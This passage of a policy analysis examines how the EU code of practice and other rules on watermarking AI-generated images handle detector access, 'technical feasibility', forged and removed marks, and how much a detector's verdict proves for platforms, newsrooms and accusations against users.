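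The code says that signatories should measure resistance to attack by whether they can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent an image's origin. Tests for forged noise and reversed marks are therefore relevant to compliance for noise watermarks. But this measure is a poor test of removal, because an attacker who stops before reversing the mark leaves nothing to detect.

The code also allows providers to log their output as an additional safeguard, but it restricts these logs to output data and creates no general commitment to retain prompts. This limits its support for one of the better protections against false attribution, which is to record each request's seed and prompt so that the provider can regenerate the original picture. A provider could keep such records only if data protection law allowed it on other grounds.

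The code bars signatories from selling or promoting tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. The ban doesn't apply to anyone who hasn't signed, whether a company or a researcher publishing attack code. It also doesn't clearly cover an editing tool that erases a watermark as a side effect. Signatories must try to preserve the metadata of pictures that users upload for editing, but the code has no matching duty for watermarks.

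The guidelines widen this gap by exempting standard edits, such as noise reduction and rescaling, from the duty to add a new mark. A tool that uses a diffusion model to clean up a picture could therefore erase its noise watermark and lawfully not add a new one, if the edit doesn't substantially change the content.

### The duty to offer a detector

A mark without a detector doesn't satisfy Article 50(2). The code requires signatories to offer free detection, and to open it to the general public if the public may see the images. Providers with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if running the detector is expensive. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups must always have free access with no volume limit. California also requires a free public detector, including a programming interface,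 but allows reasonable restrictions to protect the system's security. The Chinese Measures instead require platforms to check the metadata of uploaded files and label what they find.

A provider can therefore no longer assume that attackers lack access to its detector. The European code encourages rate limits on queries. These help against attacks that need very many queries, but not against DRIFT, which may need only a few. Giving researchers unlimited access weakens this protection if an attacker can pose as a researcher.

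Privacy rules also make such attacks harder to spot. Signatories must delete uploaded pictures immediately after checking them and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. The code doesn't specify whether the temporary fingerprints that Google's detector keeps count as minimal data.

The guidelines favour standard detectors that people can run on their own devices. Until such detectors exist for watermarks, a provider may run its own online service. A noise watermark suits an online service much better than local detection, because its detector needs the secret key and a diffusion model for inversion, which takes a lot of computation. Anyone who extracted the key from a local detector could test removal attempts without limit, and for most schemes could also write the mark into new noise. The public-key version of the PRC watermark doesn't solve this, because it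 makes the writing key public and keeps the detection key secret.

Providers must also make their detectors work together. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to adopt at least one of several options, such as a common interface that forwards queries to the right provider, a shared detector, or a publicly readable "signpost" in the image showing which detector to use. A common interface suits noise watermarks best because each provider can keep its key and model on its own servers. A signpost would be a second mark in the image, and it must not weaken the noise watermark.

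A signatory that replaces its detector must still be able to recognize its older images. For noise watermarks, this could mean keeping old keys and old versions of the model for as long as the duty lasts.

### Two readings of "technically feasible"

On a lenient reading, the phrase excuses weaknesses that no available watermark avoids. The guidelines support this reading because they don't require providers to use a method that is still in development or not on the market, and they take the cost of implementation into account. They also treat the state of the art as what practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Since researchers have removed every major noise watermark, and Google considers perfect security impossible for its own mark, a provider could argue that resistance to a determined attacker is not yet feasible.

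On a stricter reading, the phrase sets a standard that rises over time. The same guidelines require providers to adapt their marking and detection continuously, in a timely and proportionate manner, as technology improves. They also describe feasibility as objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular provider's resources. Lawyers at Covington, commenting on the draft guidelines, took this to mean that a small company can't call compliance infeasible just because it would be expensive for that company. A weakness that is excusable in 2026 might not be in 2028 if a better scheme is in common use by then.

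The two readings are compatible, because the first describes what the law excuses today and the second describes when it will stop doing so. The guidelines contain both ideas, so a provider that relied only on the first would be ignoring its duty to keep up. It is harder to decide when a published defence has become accepted practice.

Some improvements to noise watermarks already look difficult for a provider to refuse. Using a new key for each image stops averaging attacks on Gaussian Shading, and Gaussian Shading++ offers a way for the detector to identify the key. Checking for reversed marks takes almost no computation. Searching over crops and rotations takes more, but it addresses ordinary processing, which the code treats most strictly. Lee and Chang's one-time rotations are also an option, but they are recent and their security proof has a gap, so a provider could reasonably wait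 for further tests.

A regulator might also ask whether a provider should replace its noise watermark with a mark added after generation. SynthID shows that such marks can work at a very large scale, but Google's published tests don't compare it with noise watermarks. Without a test that puts both kinds of mark through the same attacks, the regulator and the provider would both struggle to prove whether a feasible alternative is more robust.

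## How much does a detector's verdict prove?

An image may be AI-generated even if a detector finds no mark. A detection is almost certainly not due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the provider made the image or that the user whose number is in the mark requested it. How much these limits matter depends on who relies on the verdict and how many of the images they check come from people trying to deceive them.

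### No mark found

A detector may find no watermark because the image is an ordinary photograph, because its generator adds no mark, or because cropping or an attack destroyed the mark. The detector may also not recognize marks from the company whose tool made the image. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, called this the "one big catch" of Google's public detector, which recognizes images from the tools of only four companies.

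Suppose that a share $p$ of the images someone checks are generated, and that the detector can still read a mark on a share $c$ of those. Leaving aside false alarms, an image without a detectable mark is generated with probability

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) gives a rough starting value for $p$. The British fact-checking charity found that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. That total may include claims with no picture, so the share among pictures could be higher. If the detector can read a mark on 90% of generated images, a "no mark" result lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 25% to 3%. The probability falls only to 14% if the detector can read a mark on half of them, and to 23% if it can read one on a tenth.

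Watermarks are probably least common on the images that matter most, because a careful deceiver will choose a generator that adds no mark or remove the mark afterwards. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, says that a missing mark means little unless most generators add one. Hof thinks hundreds of companies probably host open models, and each would have to switch on marking itself.

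A deceiver can also run the detector first and publish the fake alongside a result showing no watermark. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) warns in its title that Google's detector will give malicious actors the best certificate of authenticity.

### Mark found

Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million checks a million images, 900,000 of them unmarked. It will raise about one false alarm on average. Now suppose someone has tried to forge a mark on one in every 10,000 of the unmarked images, and 95% of these attempts succeed. The 95% figure is the lowest success rate Müller and colleagues measured for Gaussian Shading at the end of their optimization attack. The one-in-10,000 share is only an assumption, and the table also assumes that the detector finds every genuine mark.

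| Images | Number | Detector finds a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the provider | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unmarked, no forgery attempt | 899,910 | 1 |
| Unmarked, with a forgery attempt | 90 | 86 |

Of the images the detector falsely attributes to the provider, 86 are forgeries and one is a chance match. The advertised error rate assumes no adversary, so it understates the probability that an unmarked image passes as marked by a factor of about 96.

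Tamim and colleagues point out that a claim about an image's origin depends entirely on how often the detector accepts images the provider did not make. Tests of whether a mark survives compression or blur don't measure that rate.

An attacker can use a genuine mark to discredit a real photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls this a reversal attack. The attacker uploads the photograph to an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. The tool correctly marks the result as edited with AI, and the attacker then presents the mark as proof that the whole scene is fake. This requires no optimization or technical skill.

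A fully generated picture can also be mistaken for an edited photograph. Novak used Google's tools to generate a picture of two politicians on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's Gemini chatbot misidentified it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added. A yes-or-no result cannot correct this mistake because it doesn't show how much of a picture is generated.

Hof notes that both verdicts also lose value if the provider's key leaks.

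### Labelling posts on a platform

In the example, if a platform labels every marked image as AI-generated, 99.9% of its labels are correct. That is accurate enough for labeling, but automatic removal would be risky. At the same rates, a platform that receives 100 million images a day would mislabel about 8,600 of them, and forgers would choose the images whose removal does the most damage.

Berg (2026), a journalist, reported to Google that its detector had flagged camera photographs as Google AI after they were edited in Adobe Lightroom, and warned that automated filters could suppress professional news pictures. This is a single user's report of accidental errors, but a successfully forged watermark would have the same effect on such a filter.

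Labelling is also the best use for imperfect marks. Most people who share a generated picture have no reason to attack its mark, and many don't know it is there. If 1% of the marked images in the example lose their mark to an attack and another 3% lose it to cropping and other edits, the platform still labels 96,000 out of 100,000.

The main alternative is a classifier that predicts from a picture's appearance whether it is generated. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's classifiers might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. If a classifier mislabeled 5% of real pictures, it would get 45,000 of the 900,000 unmarked images wrong. The watermark detector mislabels 87, including the forgeries.

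People who spread fakes don't always remove the watermarks. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a widely shared image that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell covered in tubes in a hospital bed. The fact-checking site Snopes found Google's watermark in it, even though the image had been screenshotted.

Young and colleagues consider the best watermarks reliable enough for "non-security critical metadata", such as a note that an image is AI-generated. However, a platform will fail to label most images from people determined to deceive. Labels are therefore useful for identifying everyday generated content, but platforms should not let viewers think that an unlabelled image is real.

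### Checking a photograph in a newsroom

Fact-checkers tend to receive pictures that someone doubts or badly wants others to believe, so forged marks are likely to be more common among them than among ordinary posts. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 disputed pictures, of which 250 are generated, and half of the generated ones have a readable mark. If 1% of the 750 real pictures carry forged marks, the detector will find about 125 genuine marks and seven forged ones. About 5% of its positive results are wrong, compared with 0.1% on the platform.

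The software around the detector can fail as well. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes checking a picture the White House posted of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong apparently crying during her arrest. Gemini's first answer was that Google's watermark was present, and the journalists published that result. When they asked again, its answer called the picture an authentic photograph and didn't mention the watermark check. Its third answer was that the picture was not made with Google AI. The journalists couldn't tell which watermark result was wrong.

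Their conclusion that the picture was doctored still held, because it rested on evidence other than the watermark. The homeland security secretary had posted a version of the scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she had not cried. But the claim that Google's tools had made the change no longer had any support.

Fact-checkers at Lead Stories had the same problem with a video. Schenk (2026) reports in *Warning* that Gemini gave contradictory results for the same file. Google's separate detector website doesn't use the chatbot, but it can still make errors. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

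However, a poster's denial doesn't settle such a case. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically, so people may not know they have used AI.

A newsroom should therefore look for evidence that an attack on a watermark could not create. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* is a good example. The fact-checkers found Google's watermark in the picture, but they also found that people had been sharing it since at least February, which was enough to disprove the caption because the march took place on 16 May.

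### Accusing a user

Accusing a user requires much stronger evidence than labeling an image, because the provider will only investigate images that break its rules or the law. Suppose that 50 of the 100,000 genuinely marked images in the example are serious enough for the provider to act on, and that half of the 86 forgeries are harmful pictures intended to frame someone. The provider would then make 93 accusations, 43 of them (46%) against innocent users. These numbers are invented, but they show that nearly half of the accusations can be wrong even when the detector is right about 99.9% of marked images.

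A prosecutor might tell a court that the chance of an accidental match is one in a million. That figure would be correct for an image nobody had tampered with, but it is not the probability that the accused is innocent. The court would also need to know how easily someone else could have copied the mark. A forger needs only one marked picture, and Alice, the user who requested a diving cat, has published one. If she had never shared an image, forgery would be much less likely. Even a genuine mark identifies only an account, which other people may have used.

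The defence would also need a way to test the evidence. An independent expert should be able to run the detector on the disputed image, see the score as well as the verdict, and learn how the scheme performed against forgery. The provider has good reason to keep its key secret, but it could run these tests itself under the expert's supervision.

An account suspension is less serious than a conviction, and the provider can reverse it. A provider might therefore act on weaker evidence, as long as the user can appeal to a person who considers evidence besides the watermark.

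### Combining marks with signed metadata

Young and colleagues considered a system that attaches signed C2PA metadata to each image, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture's appearance. They listed 60 combinations of results that the three checks could give after various attacks and errors. Only 20 of these justified high confidence, and all 20 came about in one of two ways:

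- The signed metadata is present and valid, and its hash matches the file. (A hash is a code that changes if anything in the data changes.)
- The metadata is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the image.

A forged mark fails the second test. If an attacker copies Alice's mark onto a photograph of the moon landing, the mark leads to the record for her picture of a diving cat, and the hash in that record doesn't match the photograph's.

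But an ordinary screenshot fails the same test, because it changes the data. The two high-confidence routes work only for exact copies, whereas a noise watermark's main advantage is surviving changes to the image. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving weaker signals to forensic investigators. Under that rule, a fact-checker could still have found the mark in the McConnell screenshot, but the public would not have seen the result.

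The rule suits accusations and official statements better than everyday labels. A platform could instead show both kinds of result with different descriptions, such as "signed by the provider" and "contains a mark associated with the provider". Young and colleagues allow this if the public can clearly tell the two apart.

Signatures can also reveal who signed a file. Microsoft has described ways to add privacy protection to C2PA's signing certificates and released an open-source prototype. The company co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success, but it discusses the standard's limits openly in its report. A valid signature proves who made a statement about an image and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true.

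### Keeping records of generated images

Records of seeds and prompts could clear a user framed by a forger, but they are sensitive personal data. Storing only a fingerprint of every generated image would reveal less. The fingerprints could expose a forged mark, as the hashes do, and might still match an image after optimization has removed its mark, because the image looks much the same.

Fingerprints also have weaknesses. Young and colleagues explain that two different pictures can share a fingerprint by accident, that attackers can create such matches deliberately, and that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. They recommend that a person review possible matches, which usually requires storing at least a small copy of each image. They therefore see fingerprints as a tool for investigating serious cases, not for issuing automatic public verdicts.

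When a watermark is used to accuse someone, the benefit of keeping records probably outweighs the drawbacks. A provider could store fingerprints and small copies of images for a limited time and let staff look at them only when someone disputes a mark. This would not help users whose provider has lost or altered its records, and it would make the records a target for theft.

### Opening or restricting the detector

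With an open detector, journalists, accused users and the public don't have to take the provider's word, but attackers can also test their work. Young and colleagues advise providers to take further precautions before opening one, such as using several watermarks or unique keys. For classifiers that judge a picture's appearance, they recommend giving access only to known partners, limiting queries and withholding confidence scores.

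Restricting access to the detector would not prevent the main attacks on noise watermarks, which don't need it. It would mainly keep attackers from knowing when an attack has succeeded. A reasonable compromise is a public detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer and limits queries, with scores available to investigators and to experts acting for an accused user.

Checking an image against many detectors also raises the number of accidental matches, just as searching many users does. Hof imagines a hundred companies that host the same open model, each with its own key. A shared service could send every image to all their detectors, sparing users a hundred separate checks. If each detector had a false-positive rate of one in a million, the combined rate would be about one in 10,000. Among 900,000 unmarked images, this would produce about 90 false alarms, slightly more than the number of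 successful forgeries in the example.

### Requiring tests against adaptive attackers

A court or platform would learn more from a test against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the scheme works and changes their method to suit it, than from a detection rate after JPEG compression. A regulator could ask providers to publish how often removal and forgery succeed for attackers who have a single marked image and a public model, and for attackers who can also query the detector.

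Young and colleagues support continual red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers, and open disclosure of the weaknesses they find. They report that such work can improve a system. When Microsoft trained a classifier on images designed to fool it, the success rate of one attack fell from 41% to 2%. That classifier judged a picture's appearance and didn't look for watermarks. Young and colleagues expect such training to stop mainly less sophisticated attackers.

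A scheme can pass every known test and still fail against a later attack, so test results would need a date and regular updates. Publishing weaknesses could help attackers, although much of the relevant attack code is already public. Cost is a weak objection to testing noise watermarks, since Tamim and colleagues reproduced a forgery attack on a free computing service.

### Proving that a camera took the picture

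Camera makers can sign real photographs, which offers an alternative to watermarking generated images. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift to this approach as generated media become more common, and they list cameras and phones from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon that already support C2PA. The incentives are better than with watermarks, because a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has good reason to keep the signature. If someone discredited a real news photograph with a forged watermark, an earlier camera signature would be strong evidence that the photograph was real.

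An attacker could still steal a signing certificate from a device and use it to sign a generated image as a camera photograph, or photograph the image on a screen with a genuine camera. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high confidence unless it signs pictures inside protected hardware. Phones are easier to secure than personal computers, whose owners can change any program. C2PA now certifies products and, since version 2.3 of its standard, gives signing certificates different security levels, but it has not yet decided how to show these levels to the public.

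The greatest harm could fall on people without cameras that sign their pictures. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may dismiss genuine pictures that lack one. Young and colleagues give the example of people who record human rights abuses, and they cite a 2025 article by the human rights organization WITNESS titled *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide: Content With or Without Provenance*. A witness may have an old phone or no internet connection, or may fear that a signature will identify them. A camera signature is therefore useful evidence for a picture that has one, but a missing signature should not count as evidence that a picture is fake.
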